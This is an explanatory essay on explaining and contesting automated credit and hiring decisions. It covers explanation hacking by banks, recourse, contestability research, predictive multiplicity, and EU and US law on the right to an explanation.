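Several explanations of the same refusal can be true at once, so a decision-maker can often choose which one to give. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that decision-makers may choose the one that serves their own interests. The paper calls this *explanation hacking*, a term that resembles "p-hacking", which means trying many statistical analyses and reporting the one that gives a welcome result.

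Górski's applicant would have got the loan at 50 or younger. Suppose they would also have got it with €4,000 less debt. The bank can then mention only the debt, say truthfully that this explanation is more helpful, and avoid a lawsuit over age.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh criticise the trend towards explanations that focus on feasible changes, because a bank can use helpfulness as an excuse for not mentioning a factor such as age. They argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead. The applicant would then learn that the bank's model counts age as well as debt, even though the applicant can change only the debt.

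An applicant who needs money by the spring might reasonably prefer advice to understanding the decision, but the bank can provide both. After the advice, it could say whether a different age or gender would have changed the result. To find out, it only has to rerun the model with that feature changed. This would have exposed the sexism in John-Mathews's counterfactual group, although it would not reveal discrimination through a proxy for gender, such as attendance at a women's college.

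Preregistration is another possible remedy. Scientists who preregister a study state how they will analyse the data before they see the results. A bank could commit itself in advance to an explanation method, its settings and a rule for deciding which features to mention. It could then no longer pick the safest reason for each applicant, such as debt for one and income for another. But it could still try many methods on past applications and register one that rarely mentions anything embarrassing. To prevent this, somebody other than the bank would have to choose the method or at least approve it.

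All these explanations are true. A decision-maker can also deceive people deliberately with false or minimal explanations, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns.

### When the bank and the applicant have opposing interests

Bordt and colleagues, who reject the use of post-hoc explanations in disputes, distinguish *cooperative* contexts, in which everyone wants the same thing, from *adversarial* ones. Engineers debugging their own model have no reason to fool themselves, so they can try several methods and learn something from each. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it.

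People often explain themselves honestly because they will meet again and would lose the other person's trust if they lied. A bank has much less reason to be candid with an applicant who receives one letter and cannot test it.

The bank also has many explanations to choose from. Using a common type of black-box model on the German credit data that John-Mathews used, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The bank also chooses the method, its settings and often the group with which it compares the applicant.

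The choice of comparison group, which changed Omar's Shapley values, can also determine whether gender appears in an explanation. Suppose a bank's score is a simple sum that gives women 10 points fewer than men, and half its customers are women. Compared with the average customer, a woman loses 5 points because of her gender, so gender has a Shapley value of −5. Compared only with other women, she loses nothing, so the value is zero. The bank could sincerely believe that comparing women with women is fairer.

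An outside examiner could not solve the problem by checking the explanations. To check whether they match the model, the examiner must be able to run it. But an examiner who can run the model can test for discrimination directly, for example by submitting the same 1,000 applications twice, with the applicants listed first as women and then as men. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanations are then redundant. With access to the source code and training data, the examiner could rule out manipulation, but could not show that the bank had picked the correct explanation, because a complex model has no single correct one.

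This argument is convincing for regulators with access to the model, but less so for applicants, who can't run any tests. A chart with a red bar beside "gender" might lead an applicant to complain, and the complaint might lead a regulator to investigate. But applicants can't count on receiving such a chart from a bank that has something to hide, as Bordt and colleagues point out. They see no alternative to forbidding black boxes and requiring interpretable or otherwise constrained models if society wants to give companies no discretion at all. They also know of no research on how interpretable models perform when interests conflict. John-Mathews's points table is a small test of this, but its arithmetic is faulty, so the result is hard to use.

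*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) is more optimistic about explanations between parties whose aims conflict. It analyses a case in which a regulator knows only part of how a lender's credit score works and does not share all of the lender's aims. In its example, both did best when the explanation focused on the parts of the score most relevant to their disagreement. An explanation that described the score as well as possible on average was less useful, but both sides still did better with either kind than when the lender was limited to very simple models.

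An average description of the model can miss the discrimination a regulator is looking for. In the points table, the length of the loan can be worth up to 37 points and gender is worth only 2, so a summary of the most important features would probably leave gender out. Yet a woman with 209 points would be refused a loan that a man with the same answers would get with 211. A regulator that asked specifically about gender would find this. Applicants would need a similar power to put their own questions to the model, because otherwise the bank decides what its explanation covers.

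## Using an explanation to change or challenge a decision

An applicant who accepts a refusal will look for recourse, and one who thinks it was a mistake will want to contest it. Most research has been about recourse.

### Planning around a refusal

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse, the ability to put a bad decision right, matters because people make long plans in which one goal is a means to the next. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and it is hard to make a new one without knowing what would get the loan approved. They compare recourse to friendship, which is valuable partly because a friend would help in many situations, including ones that never arise. Likewise, people who know they have recourse can plan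 years ahead with less anxiety.

*From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) asks what real options the advice gives people. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Getting more work experience may be a real option for one applicant but not for another who looks after a small child. The bank rarely knows about such circumstances, so it should offer several suggestions that take different amounts of time and money. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also regard recourse as recommendation rather than explanation, because good advice can leave out the main reason for a refusal, such as the applicant's age.

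### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

A counterfactual describes what would have to be different, but not how to bring it about. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera address this gap in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). The usual methods treat features as if people could change each one separately, but changing one often changes another. Dana's first bank would have approved her loan if she had earned $9,500 more. But if she took a job with that raise and charging the travel costs to her card brought her card use to 90 per cent of her limit, her estimated repayment probability would be 0.73 and the bank would still refuse her. A raise of only $6,000 would be enough if she used it to bring her card use down to 77 per cent.

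Karimi and colleagues recommend actions a person could take to change a decision, and predict the results with a model of how the person's features affect one another. Such models are hard to get right. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien add that an action can be causally possible without being a real option, for example if a woman's community would frown on her going back to college.

Advice on how to change a decision can also stop working over time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who retakes courses to reach a department's grade cutoff, then finds a year later that the cutoff has risen. This can happen because other people are competing for the same places. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulates many people seeking recourse while the threshold shifts, and measures how likely they are to succeed if they follow the advice. Across nine settings, the advice was rarely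 reliable over 50 rounds. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) examines how one person's recourse affects others who depend on the same provider. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that advice can become invalid over time whether or not it is based on a causal model.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that decision-makers honour the advice they give, either indefinitely or until a stated date, even if the rules later become stricter. A bank would sometimes have to lend to someone it now considers too risky, but it could limit such loans by setting an earlier date.

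### Who should have to change?

Recourse leaves the work to the applicant, which is unfair if the refusal was wrong. If the bank recorded Dana's income incorrectly, she should not have to earn $9,500 more. Even when a refusal is correct, very demanding advice can suggest that people who don't follow it have only themselves to blame. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think the bank should warn people that such a change is probably too burdensome. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are more cautious about such warnings, because the bank may misjudge what someone can do and discourage them from trying. Ustun, Spangher and Liu also warn, in an early paper on recourse, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), that telling consumers how to change their result may harm them.

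Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer the general worry about burdens by arguing that rich and well-connected people already have recourse, because they can pay a lawyer or call in a favour. They want to distribute recourse more fairly. This is a good reply for people who were correctly refused, but people who were refused by mistake need a way to appeal. The model letter that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose addresses both groups. It lists the changes that would lead to approval and says whom to contact if the applicant's record should already show them. If the record is correct, the applicant has until a stated date to make the changes.

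### From cooperation to conflict

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that gives a decision subject a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" broadly, to include correcting the decision, reconsidering it or running the procedure again. They chose the word "information" because facts that don't explain a decision can still help someone challenge it. If Dana learned that the model's prediction about her was very uncertain, she would have a reason to ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

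Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative. If Dana follows the bank's advice, the bank may gain a good customer. Contestation is adversarial, because the bank may lose trust or face a legal claim if she finds a mistake. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research on dozens of real disputes and lists ways operators resist challenges, such as denying responsibility, blaming human staff and withholding information.

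Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer made the final decision, Dana would also need to know how the officer used the model's output, since the officer may misuse a good prediction or correct a bad one.

To see how far counterfactuals help with contestation, Huang and Grote consider several things that could be wrong with a decision.

### Discrimination

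Suppose a model rejects Kenji for a job that he would have got with one more year of experience, or if he were white. A search for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because there is no neutral way to decide which change is smallest. They think he should be able to do so even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection. They are therefore not satisfied with Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's answer to explanation hacking, which is to give people the explanation that best helps them understand the decision. That explanation might focus on experience and leave race out.

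Features that help a person challenge a decision seldom help with recourse, which means changing something to get a better decision. This is because the features decision-makers are forbidden to use are mostly ones people cannot easily change, such as race, sex and age. Software that searches for good advice therefore leaves out the features most likely to reveal discrimination, as the counterfactuals in John-Mathews's experiment did.

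Checking each suspect feature separately can miss discrimination. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with at least 50 points, and its model gives 3 extra points to white applicants and 3 to men. A Black woman with 45 points would have 48 if she were white and 48 if she were a man, so neither change alone would get her an interview. A white man with the same record would have 51 and get one. She has a strong complaint, but only a counterfactual that changes both her race and her sex reveals it.

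With *k* suspect features and one alternative value for each, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check. That makes 7 for three features, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals take more work than they seem to. For a simple credit model, though, a computer can run the model a thousand times very quickly and report only the combinations that reverse the decision. The harder problem is that somebody has to decide which features are suspect and carry out the search honestly, and the bank has little reason to volunteer.

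A counterfactual about one person doesn't show that the model treats a whole group worse. A model can also perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against an individual. The same counterfactual can help one person more than another. Kyle Behm could point to earlier jobs in which his bipolar disorder had caused no problems, but another applicant with the same test score might have no such record.

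### A pattern that does not fit the person

A model can be accurate in general and rely on legitimate features, but still be wrong about someone unusual. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. It would not have made that prediction if he ate animal products. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95 per cent of people, he can argue that he is probably among the other 5 per cent.

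The example also shows how difficult this kind of argument is. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so Yaojun may be right that the model's reasoning doesn't apply to him and still be at high risk. He has found a flaw in the reason for the prediction, which is good grounds for a review, but he has not shown that the prediction is false. Even to find this flaw, he needs to know about diet, iron and his own illness, and he needs the hospital to give him the counterfactual about veganism rather than one about sleep or exercise.

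### Wrong data

Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's automated system refuses her because her debts are too high relative to her income, but the bank's figures are out of date. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain level, she can calculate her own ratio and see that she already qualifies. If the bank gives her a counterfactual about the size of her deposit instead, she will not discover the error. Clerical errors are more or less random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals can reliably expose them. Huang and Grote recommend asking Aisha to confirm the bank's record of her finances.

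### Correct by the bank's own standards

Huang and Grote ask what would be enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should lead a decision-maker to reverse its decision. Their paper won a best paper award at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, as reported in MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). They distinguish three decisions about the same person, where 1 means that the bank lends and 0 that it refuses:

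- The *normatively correct* decision is d\*(i) = y(i), where y(i) is 1 if person i would repay and 0 if not. It carries out the bank's basic aim of lending to people who will repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the person's true features, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the bank's threshold.
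- The *actual* decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The bank has only its recorded features, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂.

"Normatively correct" does not mean morally right. It means only that the decision fits the principle the bank has adopted.

Freiesleben and colleagues use an artificial example with a threshold of 0.5 and a single feature, which we can think of as a credit score between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals the score, so the bank should lend to everyone above 0.5. But the model's estimate is twice the score below 0.5, and 2 minus twice the score from there on. It therefore rises to 1 in the middle and falls back to 0. Four applicants with accurate records would get these results:

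| Applicant | Score and true probability | Model's estimate | Epistemically correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.2 | 0.4 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Tom | 0.4 | 0.8 | Refuse | Lend |
| Ruth | 0.6 | 0.8 | Lend | Lend |
| Ivo | 0.8 | 0.4 | Lend | Refuse |

The bank's refusal to lend to Ivo is epistemically incorrect because it breaks the bank's own rule about how much risk to accept. Its refusal to lend to Lena is epistemically correct, even though one in five people with her score would repay. If she is one of them, the refusal is normatively incorrect, but the bank could not have known that from her score.

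### Errors somewhere nearby

Explanations are supposed to help people like Ivo by revealing something that conflicts with common sense. For example, a model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German credit data refused someone who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money helped. Most people would expect the opposite and conclude that the model was wrong.

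The model was probably wrong somewhere. It was right about 68 per cent of applicants in the test data, but 70 per cent of the people in the data were good risks, so a bank could have been right slightly more often by lending to everyone. This does not show that the applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues prove what can be concluded from three such conflicts between a model and a common-sense rule, assuming in each case that the rule is correct.

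*Counterfactuals and similarity.* One rule is that two very similar people should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that the model treats them differently, one of the decisions must be wrong. Lena would have got the loan with a score of 0.26, because the model's estimate would then have been 0.52. But the true probability at that score is far below the threshold, so approving her there would have been wrong, and the bank was right to refuse her.

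The similarity rule can also mislead, because any threshold separates people who are almost identical. Even a perfect model with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse someone who scored 0.499 and accept someone who scored 0.501. A close counterfactual is therefore suspicious only if there is a reason to think the threshold should be elsewhere.

Another rule is that a higher credit score should never make someone look less likely to repay. At Ruth's score of 0.6, LIME shows the model's estimate falling as the score rises, which breaks this rule. If LIME fits the model closely enough, this proves that some of the model's estimates nearby are wrong. At a score of 0.55, for example, the model's estimate is 0.9 when it should be 0.55. But the bank lends to everyone with a score within 0.1 of Ruth's, and rightly, so the inaccurate estimates lead to no wrong decisions in that range.

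*Anchors and sufficient reasons.* Anchors, a method from the researchers who developed LIME, searches for conditions that are enough to keep the model's decision the same in nearly all similar cases. For an applicant with a score of 0.55, it might report that any score between 0.25 and 0.75 is enough for a loan. This conflicts with the sound rule that a score below 0.5 is enough for a refusal, since both rules apply to scores from 0.25 to just under 0.5. If the share of similar cases in that range is larger than the share in which the anchor fails, the model must wrongly grant a loan in at least one of them. In this example, it does so at 0.49, but its decision at 0.55 is correct.

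Ruth and the applicant at 0.55 got their loans, so they have nothing to contest. But LIME can also show that a higher score hurts applicants the bank refuses. Suppose another model's estimate of the chance of repayment falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises from 0 to 0.5, then rises back to 1. LIME would show that a higher score hurts around 0.4. Yet everyone within 0.1 of that score has less than an even chance of repaying, so the bank is right to refuse them all.

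These results show that such a conflict doesn't prove a particular decision wrong, but the conflict still has some value as evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it can be a starting point for a challenge, but consider it a weak one because most models are wrong somewhere. A sufficiently odd explanation might justify a review under Huang and Grote's lower standard. The person refused for asking for too little money surely has a reasonable claim to a review.

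### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The first is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally well supported models give the same person different outputs. Some of the choices developers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals.

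Suppose Dana's bank repeats its training process 100 times with different arbitrary choices, and 60 of the models refuse her while 40 accept her. If the epistemically correct decision is to refuse her, 40 of the models are wrong, and if it is to lend, 60 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

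The 40 per cent figure is uncomfortable for the bank, but it is the chance that the bank's process produces a model that is wrong about Dana, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. The figure would also be 40 per cent if 60 models accepted her and 40 refused her. She would then have a much better case for reversal, because most of the bank's own models would contradict its decision. With 60 refusals, most of the models support the decision, and her best complaint is that the result depended partly on luck. So she should ask how many models accepted her and how many refused her.

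The bank also has to train enough models. If exactly half of all possible models would refuse Dana and the bank checks only two, they will agree half the time, and the bank will then find no disagreement. Its estimate of disagreement would average 25 per cent instead of 50. The bank must choose the models at random, without looking at her features, or it could select ones that agree with the refusal.

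### Incorrect features

Errors in the record give a simpler argument. If Dana can prove that she earns $83,000 and the bank entered $38,000, her estimated repayment probability rises from 0.67 to 0.93, well above the threshold. The bank could reject her argument only by doubting the model it uses for everyone else. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a decision is epistemically incorrect if the model itself makes epistemically correct decisions.

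A correction doesn't always change the result. If Dana really earned $40,000, her probability would rise only to 0.69. She would be entitled to have the bank correct its record and run the model again, but not to a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people see the data about them and test corrected values to find out which errors matter. Otherwise people can check only what they entered themselves, and could miss an error such as a court judgment against someone else with the same name.

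### Evidence the model never considered

A decision can also be wrong because the model leaves something out. Suppose software flags a student for using AI to write an essay, but the student has handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history that show otherwise. Freiesleben and colleagues call such material *overruling evidence* if considering it would reverse the epistemically correct decision. Dana's new job might count, since it starts next month and the bank's formula has no input for it.

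They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if a decision-maker uses all its information as well as possible. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5, but the theorem is false for thresholds such as the 0.75 at Dana's bank.

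To see why, take 100 applicants who each seem to have an 80 per cent chance of repaying. The bank lends to all of them, and 20 default. Now suppose new evidence shows that 50 of them have a 90 per cent chance and the other 50 have a 70 per cent chance. The bank lends only to the first 50, of whom 5 default, and refuses the other 50, of whom 35 would have repaid. The number of mistakes has risen from 20 to 40.

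The bank still has a reason to use the evidence. With a threshold of 0.75, it treats a bad loan as three times as serious as a mistaken refusal, and on that scale using the evidence reduces the total harm from 60 to 50. But more evidence can lead to more mistaken refusals, so applicants as a group do not always benefit from it.

Most people who submit extra evidence will have been refused, and they will choose evidence that helps them, so a bank can reasonably ask Dana about unfavorable changes as well as favorable ones. If the bank has no data on how a new job affects repayment, she also has to explain why hers should change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and think the bank should be most open to it when its model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is very uncertain.

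### Letting people question the model

Both papers propose letting decision subjects run a limited number of their own tests. Huang and Grote call this a multi-shot approach. Dana could find out what the model would have decided if she were a man or ten years younger, or if the bank had her correct income. This would make it harder for the bank to hide an awkward counterfactual and would use knowledge about Dana that only she has.

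The limit is necessary because each answer reveals something about the model. Dana's formula contains four numbers, so someone who received exact probabilities for four well-chosen applications could work out those numbers. People can also use queries to infer sensitive information, and the methods that protect privacy work only if the number of queries is limited. With a limit of 20 queries and ten suspect features, Dana could test each feature alone and 10 of the 45 pairs, but she would have to guess which pairs were worth testing.

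People may not know what to ask, either. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which details of it matter. A good doctor asks the right questions, and a case worker of the kind Vredenburgh proposes could do the same for someone challenging a decision. A case worker who had heard Behm's history could have suggested testing whether his personality score was the reason he didn't get the job, and one with medical training could have helped Yaojun.

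Some people need someone to appeal for them, as well as advice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay because it has labelled the treatment "non-routine". The patient may be unable to concentrate for long enough to appeal, so relatives or an appointed representative should be able to do it instead. Such help is more useful if it is independent, because a case worker employed by a bank, for example, would know the bank's model well but might hesitate to look for evidence against their employer.

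### Gaming and cost

The more people learn about a model, the more easily they can manipulate it. Huang and Grote worry that privileged people will be best at this, which would increase inequality. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien reply that from a loan applicant's point of view, a successful trick is another way to get the loan, and that any objection has to be based on other people's interests. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that manipulation can be justified when the model is unfair, for example if a Black job-seeker uses a different name so that an employer takes their CV seriously.

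Gaming is a stronger objection to explanations for recourse than to explanations for contestation. An applicant who learns that opening a savings account would help can open one without becoming any more likely to repay. Learning that the model would have accepted them if they were white gives them little except grounds for a complaint. A bank that worries about gaming could therefore restrict queries about savings accounts while answering every question about race, sex and age.

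A more general problem is that supporting challenges burdens the decision-maker. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training extra models and responding to new evidence takes work, and that queries may expose trade secrets. But they suggest that if a decision-maker lacks the resources to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much burden is acceptable. They point out that the alternatives, judging models only by their overall effects or leaving their safety to independent experts, give individuals no part in the process.

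The remedies differ enough in cost that a decision-maker can adopt some without the others. Showing people their own data is cheap and catches errors that no model explanation reliably would, so there is little excuse for ever skipping it. The bank can also automatically test whether race, sex or age affected each refusal, although somebody outside the bank should check that it does. Case workers are much more expensive and make most sense where a mistake could leave someone without a home, a job or essential benefits.

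### When the rule itself is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold decision-makers to their own principles. This is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and because a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has a reason to listen to evidence that someone will. But it leaves out people who reject the principle. A student might think the school should allow AI in exams, and Dana might think a threshold of 0.75 excludes too many people who would repay. If past discrimination has made some groups poorer, even a refusal that the evidence supports may be unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge these ethical grounds for a challenge but set them aside. They also leave open who should provide the evidence and who should settle the dispute when the two sides want different things.

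Huang and Grote go further in one respect, because they let an applicant appeal to a law or moral norm against discrimination whether or not the employer accepts it. But they treat most objections to using a model as questions of justification rather than as grounds for contesting a single decision.

Dana's refusal by the second bank, which counted her recent move against her, is an example of this gap. Suppose again that she had moved to escape a violent partner, and that people in her position do default more often. All of the bank's equally good models might refuse her, and its record of her address is accurate. If she explains why she moved, the new evidence makes her look like a worse risk. She has no case by the bank's own standards, although many people would say the bank should not hold her escape against her.

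Recourse does not help Dana much either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that recourse usually begins once the target is fixed. Dana can therefore learn from it that she should wait until she has lived at her address for a year, but she cannot use it to question whether the bank should consider how long she has lived there. Diakopoulos includes this kind of objection in contestation. On his account, an applicant can dispute the facts, such as a wrong debt figure, or argue that a norm such as fair lending should override the bank's policy.

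The simple counterfactual about Dana's address is more useful for arguing about norms than for proving an error, because it identifies the rule she objects to. She may not be able to change that rule alone. Diakopoulos notes that unions, professional bodies and public-interest groups often have more resources than an individual and can keep up the pressure for longer. If other people who have fled violence receive the same explanation, they and Dana can discover that they share a complaint and bring it together.

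## What the law requires and who must answer for the decision

Dana and other people who fled violence can complain together only if they learn that the second bank counted their recent moves against them. Whether the bank has to tell them depends on where they live, what they applied for and how large a part the computer played in the decision. Even if the law entitles them to an explanation, someone still has to hold the bank accountable for what the explanation reveals.

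### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

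Article 15(1)(h) also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Only recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding introduction, mentions an explanation of the decision itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether people could demand an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system.

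Górski reports that several courts accepted the general description. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Dana could have learned from aggregate weights that the second bank's model relies heavily on card use, but card use had nothing to do with her refusal.

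Bordt and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, would have to decide what the GDPR requires. The court has since ruled on two disputes about credit scores.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that the lender had made the decision. If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In December 2023, the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A credit agency whose score is used this way can no longer refuse to explain it on the grounds that the lender made the decision.

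### The ten-euro phone contract

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an explanation must contain, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, which lawyers usually call Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

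CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. By the time her case reached the Court of Justice, an Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information. The open questions were what the company would have to tell her to comply and whether it could withhold trade secrets from her.

The Court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment, the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. One acceptable approach may be a counterfactual explanation, which would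 tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" rule out the second bank's first letter to Dana, which wrongly gave her card use as the reason. The judgment also makes explanation hacking harder, because CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. A bank that mentioned an applicant's debt but not its model's age limit would leave out part of what the applicant is entitled to know.

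A company that considers some of the information a trade secret cannot simply withhold it. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must inform an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. US courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had objected that he could not examine how COMPAS calculated his risk score. According to Górski, the courts accepted the secrecy because the sentence had a separate rationale.

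### Consumer credit and high-risk systems in the EU

The revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers more specific rights, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), borrowers can ask for human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation, and a review of the decision. They can also give their point of view. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Two days after these rights took effect, La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) told French readers how to request an explanation and a human review of a refused loan.

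These rights apply whenever the credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. If Dana lived in the EU, she would have them even if a loan officer had looked at the model's output and then made their own decision, whereas the GDPR's right might not apply in that case. But the directive does not cover mortgages, so Aisha, whose bank used outdated figures about her debts, would still have to rely on the GDPR.

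Article 18(3) of the directive might help Dana even more. It requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Dana had no case by the second bank's own standards, but the directive sets a standard that the bank did not choose. Under it, she could argue that the length of time at an address is not a financial circumstance, or that asking about it is disproportionate for a $15,000 loan. The bank would reply that time at an address helps predict default, and it is unclear who would win.

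Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers other important decisions, such as those about jobs and public benefits. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system the Act classifies as high-risk, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

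This could help Nadia, whose CV a language model rejected. The article does not require the decision to be fully automated, so the employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The employer would also have to explain what the recruiter did, not only what the model did.

Nadia cannot use Article 86 yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date on which the article will start to apply. Even then, it will apply only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it will not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right.

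### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision. In this respect, US credit law is closer than the GDPR to Vredenburgh's view that the right to an explanation applies to any opaque bureaucracy.

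The lender's duty to explain is more limited. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The second bank would owe Dana only those three words, so she would not learn how long she had to stay at her address to qualify.

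The commentary also lets lenders decide how to identify the principal reasons. One permitted method compares the applicant with all applicants, and another with those who scored at or just above the passing mark. At Dana's first bank, the two methods would give different answers. Compared with an average applicant, she lost most because of her card use. Now suppose that people who only just qualify earn $46,000 on average, use 80 per cent of their card limit and ask for $14,000. Using the bank's formula, we can calculate how far Dana falls behind them:

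- Her income costs her 0.04 × 8 = 0.32.
- Her card use costs her 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.
- The size of the loan costs her 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.

Dana's income is now by far the most important reason. If the bank named only one reason, the first method would lead her to pay down her card, and the second would lead her to look for a better-paid job.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had issued guidance that lenders using complex models must still give accurate reasons under these rules, and that a vague phrase like "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the bureau withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but it is less clear how specific the reasons must be when a model uses unusual data. States are also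 passing their own laws on automated decisions, such as Colorado's SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | When it applies | What people can learn | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, including scores that a decision-maker draws on strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | 2018 |
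| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on high-risk systems, if no other EU law provides the right | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The principal reasons | 1970s |

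### How the legal tests compare with the moral ones

After Dun & Bradstreet, the GDPR requires an explanation to be true to the procedure, understandable to the person who asked for it and useful for challenging the decision. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed these standards, among others. None of the explanation rights in the table expressly requires explanations to be equally good for different groups. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) points out that legal explanations may be written for an "average" customer and need not be in the recipient's native language. An applicant who reads the language poorly could therefore receive a lawful explanation and understand little of it.

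The laws contain much less about whether the decision-maker's rules are defensible. For informed self-advocacy, people need the main reasons for a rule so that they can object to it as well as follow it. US law expressly lets lenders leave out why a factor matters. In Europe, official guidelines on the GDPR go further than the regulation itself. Górski notes that, under these guidelines, organisations should explain why they consider the categories of data they use pertinent. That explanation would have told Dana why the bank thought her recent move made her a risk.

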